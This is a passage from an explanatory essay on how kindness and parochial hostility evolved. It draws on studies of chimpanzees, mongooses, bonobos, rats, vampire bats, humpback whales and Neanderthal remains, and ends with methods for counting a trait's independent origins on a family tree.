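Hannes Rusch reviewed this and similar models in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), and warned against overlooking direct benefits and relatedness when interpreting them. A fighter shares in whatever its side wins, and if its share outweighs the risk, fighting isn't altruism. If members of a group are close kin, Hamilton's rule may explain much of their sacrifice.

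Choi and Bowles considered the direct benefit, but in their simulations the extra risk of death far outweighed it. They also kept kinship low by making people move often and choose mates at random within the group. But after a conquest, the children of a single group fill the losers' land, and many of them will be related.

The model also leaves out people who would fight only in self-defence. Its tolerant altruists provide for their group but won't defend it against attack, although many real people and animals would do both. So in the model, willingness to die for the group goes with hostility to outsiders partly because all fighters are assumed to be hostile.

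Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence of genes for these traits, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. Their model shows that war could have favoured altruism, but shared care of the young and joint foraging could also have favoured it without war.

### Chimpanzees that kill their neighbours

Chimpanzees are useful for judging these explanations because their groups compete fiercely but don't breed cooperatively and probably don't need to hunt together to survive. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence from study sites across Africa. At most sites, parties bunch together and travel silently to the edge of their territory, and sometimes kill a neighbour they find there. Most victims are adult males and infants.

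Chimpanzees are careful about when they confront outsiders. When researchers played the call of a strange male, chimpanzees approached only if their party had at least three adult males. Other work suggests that they confront rivals when they outnumber them by about 1.5 to 1. Lemoine and colleagues call this "parochial cooperation" rather than "parochial altruism" because they know of no evidence that any non-human animal sacrifices itself in such conflicts. Hostility also seems to depend on having neighbours. Researchers have seen no killings between groups at Bossou in Guinea, where human settlements surround the chimpanzees, or at Fongoli in Senegal, where chimpanzees are thinly spread.

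Killing outsiders can bring a group large benefits. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzee community in Uganda's Kibale National Park killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into 6.4 square kilometres of that area, enlarging its territory by 22%. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later rates, a female that lived to 50 would have 7.4 offspring that reached age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

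This is a before-and-after comparison of one community, so something else may have changed at the same time. The obvious candidate is the fruit supply, but the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion. Wood and colleagues estimate that the infant death rate was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 21.5. Males from the community fathered all the infants, so the males that did the killing benefited as a group. A male that stayed at home would also have benefited, so it is still hard to explain why any of them take the risk.

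According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, the western and central clusters of the Ngogo community began to avoid each other in 2015, a year after the deaths of several adult males who may have held the community together. By 2018 the clusters had split into separate groups with separate territories. *Data from: Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 attacks by one group on the other, which killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

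Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the victims' death rate as about 3,376 per 100,000 a year, more than 30 times the median for other chimpanzee populations. At that rate the Central group was losing almost as large a share of its members each year as Choi and Bowles's warlike populations lost in a generation. The victims had lived, groomed and patrolled with their attackers' group for years. One of them, a male called Morton, had been friends with a male called Garrison, who ended up on the other side. Members of Garrison's group killed Morton in 2024, as Dunn (2026) notes in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*

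Aaron Sandel, who led the study, thinks changes in relationships can divide a community and lead to killing even without language, ethnicity or ideology. Michael Wilson, a primatologist who did not take part, asks what made the relationships change and suggests competition for territory or food, but the cause is not yet known.

Either way, the split is hard for the repeated-interaction hypothesis to explain. These chimpanzees had interacted for years, but that history didn't protect them from each other once they belonged to different groups. A supporter could reply that the two sides had largely stopped interacting by then. But if their goodwill ended when the interactions did, it was closer to an alliance than to kindness.

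### Mongooses that fight for their females

Banded mongooses, small African carnivores, live in groups of about 20 adults and raise their pups together. They also fight neighbouring groups, sometimes several times a month. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) reports that these fights account for at least 10% of adult deaths with a known cause. In a typical year the fights kill 0.4% of adults, compared with 0.3% for chimpanzees, 0.2% for human hunter-gatherers, and zero for meerkats, close relatives of banded mongooses that also raise their young together. So shared care of the young doesn't by itself make a species this violent towards outsiders.

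Female mongooses usually start the fights between groups. Johnstone, Cant and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal* that females mate with males from the other group during the battle, while the males of their own group do most of the fighting and dying. Mongooses rarely leave the group they were born in, so a female's groupmates are often her relatives, and the University of Cambridge describes the fights as her way of avoiding inbreeding.

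Johnstone and colleagues also extended a standard model of animal aggression to groups in which a few members can start a fight that involves everyone. If those members gain more from fighting than the rest do, severe violence can evolve even though it leaves the population as a whole worse off. In Choi and Bowles's account, fighters sacrifice themselves for their group, whereas a female mongoose that leads her group into battle exposes her companions to danger for her own benefit.

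It also isn't clear that fighting brings mongooses closer together. In *The dynamics of social cohesion in response to simulated intergroup conflict*, Preston, Thompson and colleagues (2021) exposed five wild groups to the scents and calls of a rival group, and later to four of its males in covered traps. The researchers uncovered the traps for five minutes. The mongooses called, gathered together and advanced. They groomed each other more for the first five minutes, but then grooming fell sharply and stayed low for the next two days. Grooming also fell in control trials with the group's own scents and members, but without the initial rise. The researchers ran those trials at a different time of year, so the comparison is rough.

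Preston and colleagues list mixed results for other species. After encounters with outsiders, friendly contact among groupmates increased in green woodhoopoes (an African bird), dwarf mongooses and a cichlid fish, but decreased in Javan gibbons. Captive capuchin monkeys became more aggressive towards their own groupmates after such encounters.

### Ants that recognise a smell

Neighbouring colonies of many ant species fight over food and territory. But the size of the group an ant tolerates can vary enormously. Argentine ants, which people have accidentally carried around the world, form "supercolonies" of countless connected nests. Workers from the same supercolony mix peacefully even if their nests are hundreds of kilometres apart. Where two supercolonies meet, as they do in southern California, their workers kill each other in huge numbers.

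Kinship can't explain the peace within a supercolony, because workers in the same nest may be no more closely related than workers from distant nests. Like other ants, they accept any ant that smells similar enough to their own colony. This rule may have evolved when colonies were single families, but it can now cover millions of unrelated ants. As with rescue, ants could live peacefully with some ants and fight others without caring about any of them.

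### How rats learn whom to help

Rats seem to learn which animals count as their own. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues tested this in 2014 with the trapped-rat task and two laboratory strains, one white and one with black patches. White rats freed both white cagemates and white strangers, but not patched strangers.

The researchers then housed white rats with a patched companion. The white rats freed that companion when it was trapped, and they also freed patched rats they had never met. Living with one patched rat had led them to help others that looked like it.

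In the most revealing test, the researchers moved white pups to patched mothers at birth, so the pups grew up without seeing others of their own strain. As adults, they freed patched strangers but not white ones. They helped the type of rat they had lived with, and had no built-in preference for animals that shared their genes or looked like them. Lifelong exposure to their own appearance and smell did not lead them to help white rats either.

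In nature, a rat pup usually grows up with family and neighbours, so a rule such as "help those who resemble your companions" would mostly benefit kin. The rule also includes strangers that look or smell familiar, and it excludes relatives that don't. This is much like the rough rule that Soares and Yudkowsky imagine for human ancestors who could not tell who was a cousin. It suggests that which others an animal cares about can depend on its upbringing, and that a little contact can widen that group.

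Indifference is enough to explain why some rats left a stranger in a tube, which is different from attacking it. Caring only about one's own group doesn't imply any wish to harm outsiders.

### Bonobos across the border

Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. They live in distinct groups and can be aggressive, but in Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, a researcher named Brooks points out that they don't have lethal conflicts between groups and instead form tolerant, cooperative associations.

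Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed two neighbouring bonobo groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They reported in 2023 that when the groups met, bonobos groomed, formed alliances with and shared food with members of the other group, although they were not close relatives and got no immediate return. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group also cooperated most with the other group, and they tended to choose cooperative partners.

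The most helpful bonobos were also the friendliest to the other group. If care for the group depended on hostility to outsiders, they should have been the least friendly. But this evidence comes from only two groups, and bonobos may benefit in the long run from cooperative partners in either group.

Experiments also show bonobos helping strangers. In one, bonobos let strangers in to share their food. They may have wanted company, but Jingzhi Tan and colleagues later ruled that out with a test in which a bonobo could release fruit to a stranger in another room. Bonobos released the fruit even though they got none and couldn't join the stranger.

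Bonobos are somewhat wary of outsiders. *Increased alertness and moderate ingroup cohesion in bonobos’ response to outgroup cues* reports that they became more watchful and drew somewhat closer together in response to signs of another group, and notes that their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rise during real encounters. They may have kept part of a response to rival groups that they share with chimpanzees, but have less reason to act on it. A common suggestion is that bonobos compete less because their food is more plentiful or more reliable, but the cause is uncertain.

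### One hormone for care and conflict

The best evidence that care and hostility share a mechanism comes from oxytocin, the hormone that prairie voles need to console their companions. In 2017 Samuni and colleagues measured oxytocin in the urine of ten male and ten female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Levels were higher immediately before and during conflicts with other groups than during any other activity the researchers examined, according to the Max Planck Society's *Oxytocin enhances social affiliation in chimpanzee groups*.

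But oxytocin was also high when chimpanzees hunted together, with no rival group involved. Neither friendly contact within the group nor the danger of being near the border explained the levels. Oxytocin seems to rise during coordinated action of any kind, and to rise further when the opponents are other chimpanzees. The study can't show whether oxytocin made the chimpanzees fight or whether preparing to fight released it.

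In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (2019), Zhang, Gross and colleagues had 480 men play a game in which one group could spend money to attack another, which could spend money to defend itself. Men given oxytocin spent less on attacking, although they coordinated their attacks better. The lower spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that oxytocin creates hostility to outsiders.

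Triki, Daughters and De Dreu (2022), in *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, review evidence from fish, birds and mammals and conclude that oxytocin increases concern for one's own group and, with it, willingness to take part in conflict. A mother's defence of her young works the same way. Oxytocin helps her bond with them, and she attacks whatever threatens them because she is attached to them. She doesn't need a separate dislike of strangers, and can leave a stranger alone if it poses no threat.

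Oxytocin doesn't necessarily also make animals kind to outsiders. In *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025) found no link between oxytocin and kindness to outsiders in bonobos, the species where it would be most expected.

### Helping insiders without harming outsiders

People favour their own groups. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea that Choi and Bowles describe, people gave more to members of their own language group. When someone was ungenerous to a member of their group, they also punished the offender more severely if the offender came from another language group. But Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, points out that experiments on parochial altruism have had mixed results. Böhm distinguishes a weak form, in which people make sacrifices for insiders and do nothing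 for outsiders, from a strong form, in which they are also willing to harm outsiders.

Many experiments can't distinguish care for the group from hostility to outsiders, because the only way to help one's own side is to hurt the other. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv solved this problem in 2008 by letting players keep some money or put it in either of two pools. Both pools benefited the player's own group equally, but one also took money from the members of a rival group. Players who gave up money overwhelmingly chose the pool that did no harm, showing little wish to hurt the other side when they could help their own without doing so.

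Laboratory groups have no history of violence, so real conflicts may be different. *Cooperation and conflict* describes field experiments in Northern Ireland that measured how much Catholics and Protestants donated to schools and whether they posted letters they found in the street. Where people had experienced more conflict, they gave less to the other side's schools and returned fewer of its letters, but they were no more helpful to their own side. Conflict had reduced concern for outsiders without increasing concern for insiders, which we would not expect if the two always changed together.

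In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) developed separate measures of altruism and parochialism and used them in five studies with 1,121 people from groups in real conflicts of varying intensity. Studies like these can test directly whether the most devoted members of a group are also the most hostile to its rivals.

Hostility to outsiders looks more like a response to competition than a part of caring for companions. Female mongooses start wars that don't benefit their companions, and bonobos can be generous to both their own group and its neighbours. Where groups do compete, however, attachment to companions gives an animal a reason to fight, and it feels no need to spare outsiders it doesn't care about. War may still have strengthened altruism in our own ancestors, as Choi and Bowles propose. But a species could probably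 evolve concern for companions without war, and whether that concern extended to strangers would depend on how its members learned to recognise companions and on what strangers could take from them.

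## Who looks after those who can never repay?

A starling that feeds a neighbour's chicks may later get help at its own nest, but an animal that looks after a severely disabled infant, an orphan or a member of another species usually gets little or nothing back from the one it helps. These cases are the hardest test of kindness. They are also rare, so much of the evidence consists of single stories, most of which have several possible explanations.

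Ruling out repayment still leaves four explanations besides concern for the animal being helped. The helper may be a relative. It may be responding as a parent would, even though the animal isn't its own young. It may be a young female practising for motherhood. Or it may benefit in some other way, for example by driving off a predator that also threatens its own family.

### A disabled infant at Mahale

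In January 2011 a wild chimpanzee called Christina gave birth to a severely disabled daughter in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. *An observation of a severely disabled infant chimpanzee in the wild* (Matsumoto, Itoh and colleagues, 2016) describes symptoms like those of a captive chimpanzee with a condition resembling Down syndrome. The infant didn't sit up until her twentieth month, while healthy infants sit up by six months. Nobody saw her walk or eat plants. Her feet couldn't grip her mother's hair, so Christina held her with one hand and walked on three limbs. Christina also had to lift her to the breast, and once gave up fishing for ants in a tree because she needed one arm to hang on and the other to hold the infant.

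Christina's adolescent daughter Xantip helped. When the infant was 10 to 11 months old, Xantip looked after her for 14% of the time researchers were watching, and Christina sometimes handed her over before feeding. Researchers did not see Xantip helping after she had her own baby in November 2012. Christina's infant disappeared the following month, aged 23 months. Matsumoto and colleagues think the loss of Xantip's help may have made things harder for Christina, but they don't know why the infant died.

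Kinship explains who helped with the chimpanzee Christina's disabled daughter. Christina had been fairly relaxed about letting non-relatives hold her earlier infants, but she didn't let them hold this one, so they had little chance to show whether they would have helped. Her own care is better evidence of concern. A mother with a fixed routine would have carried this infant like the others and dropped her, but Christina changed how she walked, climbed and nursed to suit what her daughter couldn't do.

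Some monkeys make similar adjustments. In a group of Japanese macaques on Awaji Island, 16% of infants were born with malformed limbs, and mothers carried these infants for longer than usual. But the captive chimpanzee with the similar condition was neglected by her mother, and humans had to rear her.

### Orphans in the Taï forest

Chimpanzees that lose their mothers before the age of five normally die. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) describes orphans in three communities in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast over 27 years. Other chimpanzees adopted 18 of the 36 orphans that survived for more than two months. The researchers counted an adoption only if the adopter stayed with the orphan for at least two months, waited for it when travelling, protected it in conflicts and shared food with it.

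Males carried out ten of the 18 adoptions, which is surprising because male chimpanzees do little for their own young. Genetic tests on four of the orphans adopted by adult males found that one was the adopter's son and the other three were unrelated to their adopters. One of those three was Gia, an infant female whom a male called Porthos carried on his back for 17 months, even during encounters with neighbouring groups, until he died of anthrax. Another male, Fredy, shared his nest every night with an unrelated infant called Victor. One day Fredy spent two hours cracking 196 nuts and gave Victor pieces of 79% of them.

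Kinship can't explain these adoptions, and orphans with close relatives in the group were no more likely to find an adopter. Males are unlikely to adopt for practice at parenting, since they will do little of it. A male orphan might become an ally, but that wouldn't explain why Porthos adopted a female. Boesch and colleagues also consider whether adopting improves a male's reputation, but they don't yet know whether adopters father more young.

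Misdirected parental care is harder to rule out. Chimpanzees mate with many partners, so a male can't be sure which infants are his. One male, Fredy, adopted three infants, one of whom was his son. But if males adopted any infant that might be theirs, we would expect them to care for infants whose mothers were still alive too, and they seldom do.

It is less certain that the orphans benefited. Adopted orphans were no more likely than other orphans to be alive two years after their mothers' deaths. The sample is small, and Boesch and colleagues blame the high death rate at Taï, where disease killed many chimpanzees, including adopters. Some adopted orphans did grow normally, which orphans often don't. The care also had limits. A middle-ranking male called Ulysse abandoned two orphans after rival males began harassing them.

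Taï may be unusual. *‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* (Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues, 2014) reports that adopters in East African communities have been older siblings, females without young of their own and one grandmother. Boesch and colleagues suggest that leopards, which are common at Taï, made chimpanzees there depend on one another for defence and care of the injured, and that this solidarity later spread to orphans. If so, generosity to the helpless began with a specific pressure, predation. But the regions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

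### Squirrels that adopt only relatives

North American red squirrels live alone and defend their own territories, so a female that adopts an orphan gains neither a companion nor a larger group. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, found only five adoptions in 2,230 litters over 19 years in Yukon, Canada. All five adopters were relatives of the orphan, although most of the nursing females nearby were not. Random choice among those females would have produced this result only 1% of the time. In 29 other litters, the mother died while another nursing female lived nearby, but no female adopted the pups. Only two of these litters had a relative among the neighbours.

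Hamilton's rule (rb > c) can explain why those two relatives didn't adopt. The orphan's chance of surviving to the next spring in its new nest is b, and c is half the number of her own pups the adopter can expect to lose, because her relatedness to them is 1/2. The researchers' results imply that a pup alone in a nest has about a 35% chance of surviving, and that each extra littermate lowers every pup's chance by about 3.5 percentage points.

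Suppose a mother of two could adopt an orphan with r = 1/8, the relatedness of a first cousin. Her litter would grow from two to three, and each pup's chance of surviving would fall from about 31.8% to 28.3%. Her own two pups would lose 2 × 0.035 = 0.07 expected survivors, so c = 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035. The orphan would gain a 28.3% chance of surviving, so rb = 0.125 × 0.283, also about 0.035, and adopting would almost exactly break even. The table applies the same calculation to all seven cases in which a relative was available.

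| Adopter's own pups | Relatedness (r) | Gain (rb) | Cost (c) | Difference | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.088 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0353 | 0.0351 | 0.0002 | Yes (two cases) |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.053 | −0.022 | No (two cases) |

The rule correctly predicts all seven cases, but two of the predictions depend on a difference of 0.0002, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The calculation assumes that the orphan would certainly have died otherwise, which may exaggerate the benefit. It also assumes that the adoptive mother nursed the orphan for the full period, though four of the orphans were at least 43 days old and squirrels are weaned at 70 days. The two females with no pups of their own would have gained more by taking two orphans, but each took one.

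Kinship is still by far the best explanation. When researchers moved pups between nests in earlier experiments, foster pups grew as fast as the females' own, so mothers don't seem to treat unrelated pups differently once they are in the nest. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female recognises the dead mother, rather than the orphan, as a relative. She may feel something for the orphan she takes in, but selection seems to have limited this help to family.

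### Infants from another group

Two female bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, went much further in 2019, when each adopted an infant female from outside her own group (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021, *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group*). Marie, who was about 18, already had two young daughters when she took in Flora, aged about two and a half. She nursed Flora and carried her along with her own younger daughter. Chio, who was over 50, took in Ruby, aged about three. At the last report, both infants were alive and still with their adopters, Flora after 18 months and Ruby after 12.

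Genetic tests ruled out kinship through the female line. Kinship through males is possible, but it is an unlikely motive because bonobos mate with many partners. Neither female needed practice at mothering, since Marie was already raising two daughters and Chio was probably past having young. The infants might become useful allies one day, even if they moved to a neighbouring group, but Chio would have had to live a long time to benefit.

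An attraction to infants could explain both adoptions. Chio had groomed and carried two other infants when their mothers were in poor health, which looks like concern, but she had also carried a dead monkey of another species for over a month. Nobody saw how Flora and Ruby came to be with their adopters. Flora's mother may still have been alive, and female bonobos sometimes kidnap infants, so Marie may have taken Flora from her. Marie still looked after Flora well, though she groomed her own daughters more. When Marie heard Flora scream and stopped to let her climb on, she was responding to what Flora wanted.

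### The bat that fed its partner's pup

The vampire bat case is better documented, because the researchers were already filming the colony. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* (Razik, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes two females, Lilith and BD, who came from sites 340 km apart and first met in captivity. Over about eight weeks BD became Lilith's main grooming partner and gave her more food than any other bat did. Lilith gave birth, fell ill, and died 19 days later. By then BD, who had not been producing milk when they met, was nursing the pup. She kept grooming, feeding and nursing it until the study ended seven weeks later.

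BD ranked fifth in the colony for both grooming and feeding other adults, so she wasn't unusually generous. She groomed Lilith's pup for an average of 52 seconds an hour, but none of the seven other young bats for more than 4. Her relationship with Lilith seems to have determined which pup she helped.

The case is also a very small, accidental test of whether bats' help depends on getting help back. As Lilith became too ill to return favours, BD fed her more, and then fed a pup that could not yet do anything in return. Daughters stay in their mothers' colonies, so the pup might eventually have helped BD. But pups aren't weaned until about nine months, and BD could have helped another adult that would have returned favours much sooner. Razik and colleagues predict that if adopters benefit from later help, vampire bats should adopt female pups more often than males. They think adoption is more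 likely a by-product of ordinary parental care, set off by a rare situation, and captivity may have raised the chance of it.

### Do humpback whales protect seals?

Killer whales that eat mammals hunt humpback calves but rarely attack healthy adults. Humpbacks often approach these killer whales anyway. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016) compiles 115 encounters from 1951 to 2012. In 56 of them, humpbacks interacted with killer whales whose prey observers could identify. Only 11% of the prey were humpbacks, and the rest were mostly seals, sea lions and other whales. The humpbacks often charged, bellowed or lashed out with their tails and flippers, sometimes for hours.

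This may have saved some of the victims. When the prey wasn't a humpback and observers knew its fate, at least 8 of 44 escaped. But we can't tell from this how many would have escaped anyway, and people are more likely to report a dramatic rescue than a whale that swims past.

The humpbacks probably come because they hear the killer whales. Mammal-eating killer whales hunt quietly but often call once they attack, and some humpbacks arrived from more than a kilometre away, too far to see the victim. A humpback that responds to every attack will sometimes save a humpback calf. That calf may well be a relative, because humpbacks tend to return to their mothers' feeding and breeding areas. Pitman and colleagues suggest that the benefit to other species is "spillover" from this defence. Harassing killer whales might also drive them away from the humpbacks' own young, in which case a seal's escape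 would be a by-product.

This explains why humpbacks set out, but not why they keep harassing the killer whales after finding that the victim is a seal. The humpbacks seem to notice the difference. They always acted aggressively when the victim was another humpback, but when it wasn't, some attacked, some watched and some left. On at least five occasions, a seal or sea lion was probably already dead when the humpbacks arrived. Pitman thinks one video of a sea lion's death shows humpbacks swatting at the killer whales, while four co-authors think the humpbacks were trying to hit the sea lion.

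Hostility to killer whales is therefore a better explanation than concern for seals. In an experiment by Warneken and colleagues, chimpanzees handed sticks to a person. This is stronger evidence that an animal can help another species on purpose, though the person was not in danger.

### Reading care from bones

In our own lineage, the evidence comes from the bones of people who lived for years with serious injuries or disabilities. The oldest well-known case is a skull from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old. Its owner had lost all but one tooth, and bone had filled in the empty sockets, which takes years. The team that described the skull in 2005 suggested that companions might have helped its owner find or prepare soft food.

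The archaeologist Lorna Tilley developed a method for making such inferences, called the bioarchaeology of care. The researcher first describes the remains and diagnoses the condition, then works out what the person could not have done in that place and way of life. The researcher next estimates what help the person would have needed, which might mean feeding and washing or just a slower pace of travel. The researcher asks what this help implies about the group only after completing these steps.

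Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from Iraqi Kurdistan, is stronger evidence of care than the Dmanisi skull. A blow to the face had probably blinded one eye, he had lost his right forearm, he limped, and growths in his ear canals probably left him very hard of hearing. He lived with his injuries for years. He might have managed with any one of these impairments, but together they would have made hunting and avoiding predators very difficult.

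Sceptics doubt that survival shows care, and doubt even more that care shows compassion. In 2002 David DeGusta pointed out that other primates survive tooth loss as severe as that in an early human jaw which researchers had taken as evidence of care. The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler argued in 1991 that archaeologists too readily assumed that disabled people could contribute nothing. Every human group also supports members who produce little food, including children, and people can keep someone alive while treating them badly.

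Evidence from living primates supports the sceptics on survival. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a report of a healthy wild baboon with no upper jaw or nose, and describe a chimpanzee that lost the use of his legs to polio and got around by somersaulting. If a baboon can live without an upper jaw, the Dmanisi individual may have managed without teeth. Tilley's method partly answers this objection by requiring researchers to show that a particular person needed help, instead of inferring it from severe damage to the skeleton, but it can't establish the helper's motive.

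In 2018, Penny Spikins, Tilley and colleagues disputed some archaeologists' view that Neanderthal care was a calculated investment in companions who would recover and return to work. They argued that Neanderthals also looked after people with little prospect of contributing again, and that this care fits other signs of strong bonds in their groups, such as burial. That counts against the idea that helpers expected a future return, but they might still have been looking after relatives, or people who had helped them in the past.

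### Children who had given nothing yet

A disabled child is a better test, because it has no record of past contributions. Excavators at Sima de los Huesos in Spain found one possible example, the skull of a child who lived more than 400,000 years ago. One of the joints in the skull had closed too early, deforming the head and face. The child survived for several years, so the group evidently didn't abandon it at birth. But nobody knows whether the condition affected the child's brain, so it may not have needed more care than other children.

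Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *The child who lived*, describe a more informative case from Cova Negra, a cave near Valencia. The fossil is a piece of bone from around the right ear of a child who lived to at least the age of six. Scans showed several malformations of the inner ear. One channel was more than 3 mm wide, compared with about 0.5 mm in other Neanderthals. The child probably had severe hearing loss and attacks of disabling vertigo. The researchers ruled out five other syndromes and concluded that the child probably had Down syndrome, which would also have made the child slow to walk and perhaps too weak to suckle well.

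Five prehistoric children known to have had Down syndrome all died by 16 months, so surviving to six is remarkable. Conde-Valverde and colleagues argue that a mother in a group that moved often couldn't have provided so much care alone, so others must have helped her or taken over some of her work. They compare her with Christina at Mahale, but attribute the infant chimpanzee's death to the loss of her sister's help, a stronger claim than the original observers made.

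All of this depends on one fragment of bone. It came from a disturbed, undated layer that also held some later tools, and the researchers identified it as Neanderthal from its shape, with a probability of 94%. The diagnosis is also less certain than one from a genetic test would be. *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens* found 13 people from the last 12,000 years in northeastern Africa whose inner ears resemble the Cova Negra child's in overall shape. The canal most affected in the child looks fairly normal in them, so they don't share the details that support the diagnosis, but they are a reminder that unusual ears can have more than one cause.

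If the diagnosis is right, the child very probably needed more help than most. The child could not repay that help, but its mother could, and the helpers were probably family. *Possible Further Evidence of Low Genetic Diversity in the El Sidrón* reports rare defects in two of three neck bones from another Spanish Neanderthal site, which fits genetic evidence that the people there were close relatives. The Cova Negra child is good evidence that Neanderthals cared for a severely disabled child, but much weaker evidence that they would have cared for a stranger's child.

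### Is it only a misfire?

Many of these cases have the same deflating explanation. Selection favoured animals that responded to their own helpless young, and the response sometimes goes to the wrong recipient. Richard Dawkins has described human kindness to strangers as a misfiring of this sort, comparing it to a small bird that feeds the cuckoo chick in its nest. (He called such mistakes "blessed".)

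Parents may continue to help orphans by mistake because doing so harms their own reproduction only slightly. If helping lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 5, a parent's genes make a net gain of 1.5 each time it helps its own young (r = 1/2). A parent that helps its own young 100 times and an unrelated orphan once gains 150 − 1 = 149. A stricter parent that never helps orphans, but mistakenly ignores its own young twice, gains only 98 × 1.5 = 147. If orphans turned up ten times as often, the first parent would gain only 140, less than the stricter one. Selection can therefore leave a tendency to help orphans in place when orphans are rare or when parents have difficulty recognising their own young.

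But "misfire" describes how the behaviour relates to its evolutionary function, not what the helper wants. People who adopt a child from another country may be using feelings that evolved for raising biological children, but they love the child no less. Parental care evolved because it spread parents' genes. If that origin made concern unreal, parents wouldn't really care about their biological children either.

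The explanation does affect how far the concern extends. Red squirrels use a cue that limits adoption to relatives. An attraction to anything that looks like an infant reaches much further, and Chio's extended to a dead monkey, which had no welfare to protect. A crude cue can therefore widen an animal's help without making the animal kinder. Kindness depends on whether the helper, once it has started, responds to how the other is doing. Christina did so when she changed her way of walking, and BD may have done so when she fed a sick partner more. An animal can help indiscriminately and still attend to what the others need, and that combination is the most promising source of kindness to those who can never repay.

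Much of the behaviour in these cases seems to come from parental care, which favours the specific-pressures hypothesis. But past dealings also matter, since BD helped the pup of her closest partner and three of the Taï orphans went to their dead mothers' female friends. Repeated interaction may direct concern towards particular individuals, including some who have done nothing to earn it, more than it creates that concern.

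## How many times has kindness evolved independently?

If concern for others grew out of parental care, it may have evolved once, in some early mammal, or several times in different lineages. Only separate origins count as separate evidence, and a long list of kind species may reflect only a few origins. *Caring animals and care ethics* lists eight animals in which researchers have reported empathic helping: bonobos, chimpanzees, dogs, dolphins, elephants, humpback whales, mice and rats. Some of these reports are doubtful. The humpbacks, for instance, may just be hostile to killer whales. But even if all the reports are right, the eight animals could have inherited a tendency to help from one ancestor, since they are all mammals.

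### Counting origins on a family tree

To count how many times a trait evolved, biologists mark the species that have it on a family tree and ask which history would best explain the pattern. The simplest method is to choose the history with the fewest changes.

Suppose that 20 species help companions in distress: nine monkey species from one family, six vole species from another and five crow species from a third. Every species in these families helps. Ten other groups branched off after the three families' last common ancestor, several of them on the line leading to each family, and none of the ten helps. If helping evolved separately in all 20 species, that would take 20 changes. If it evolved once in the common ancestor and then disappeared in each of the ten other groups, that would take 11. If it evolved once in the ancestor of each family, that would take three. Helping probably evolved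 three times, because that explanation requires the fewest changes.

The history with the fewest changes isn't always the right one. If animals lose a trait much more easily than they gain it, one origin and ten losses may be more likely than three origins. Newer methods estimate how often gains and losses happen and give the probability that each ancestor had the trait. Uncertainty about the tree also affects the count. When *The evolution of parental care in insects* allowed for 1,000 different versions of the insect tree, the number of possible changes went up.

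Counting species instead of origins can make a weak pattern look overwhelming. Suppose the three helpful families all share the care of their young, as a quarter of all families do. If helping had nothing to do with shared care, the chance that three separate origins would all fall in such families would be (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Someone who treated the 20 species as independent would calculate (1/4)²⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

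Standard statistical corrections don't completely solve this problem. *Inferring Methionine Sulfoxidation and serine Phosphorylation crosstalk from Phylogenetic analyses*, a paper on protein chemistry, describes a warning from the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn. Two traits may arise in the same ancestor for unrelated reasons, and all its descendants may then keep both. For example, thousands of living mammal species have hair and make milk, but that isn't evidence that hair leads to milk. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* therefore recommends using family trees large enough to include several origins of the traits.

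Biologists can also measure a trait's phylogenetic signal, the tendency of close relatives to resemble each other more than species picked at random. One common measure, Blomberg's K, is near 0 when relatives are no more alike than other species, and 1 when they are as alike as expected if the trait had drifted randomly along the branches of the family tree. *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* gives K values from 0.62 to 1.47 for various features of genomes. Chance can produce an apparent signal. For *Oh, the places you will grow*, a paper on butterfly size, researchers assigned random values to the species on an invented tree of 159 species 10,000 times, and the test wrongly detected a signal 459 times.

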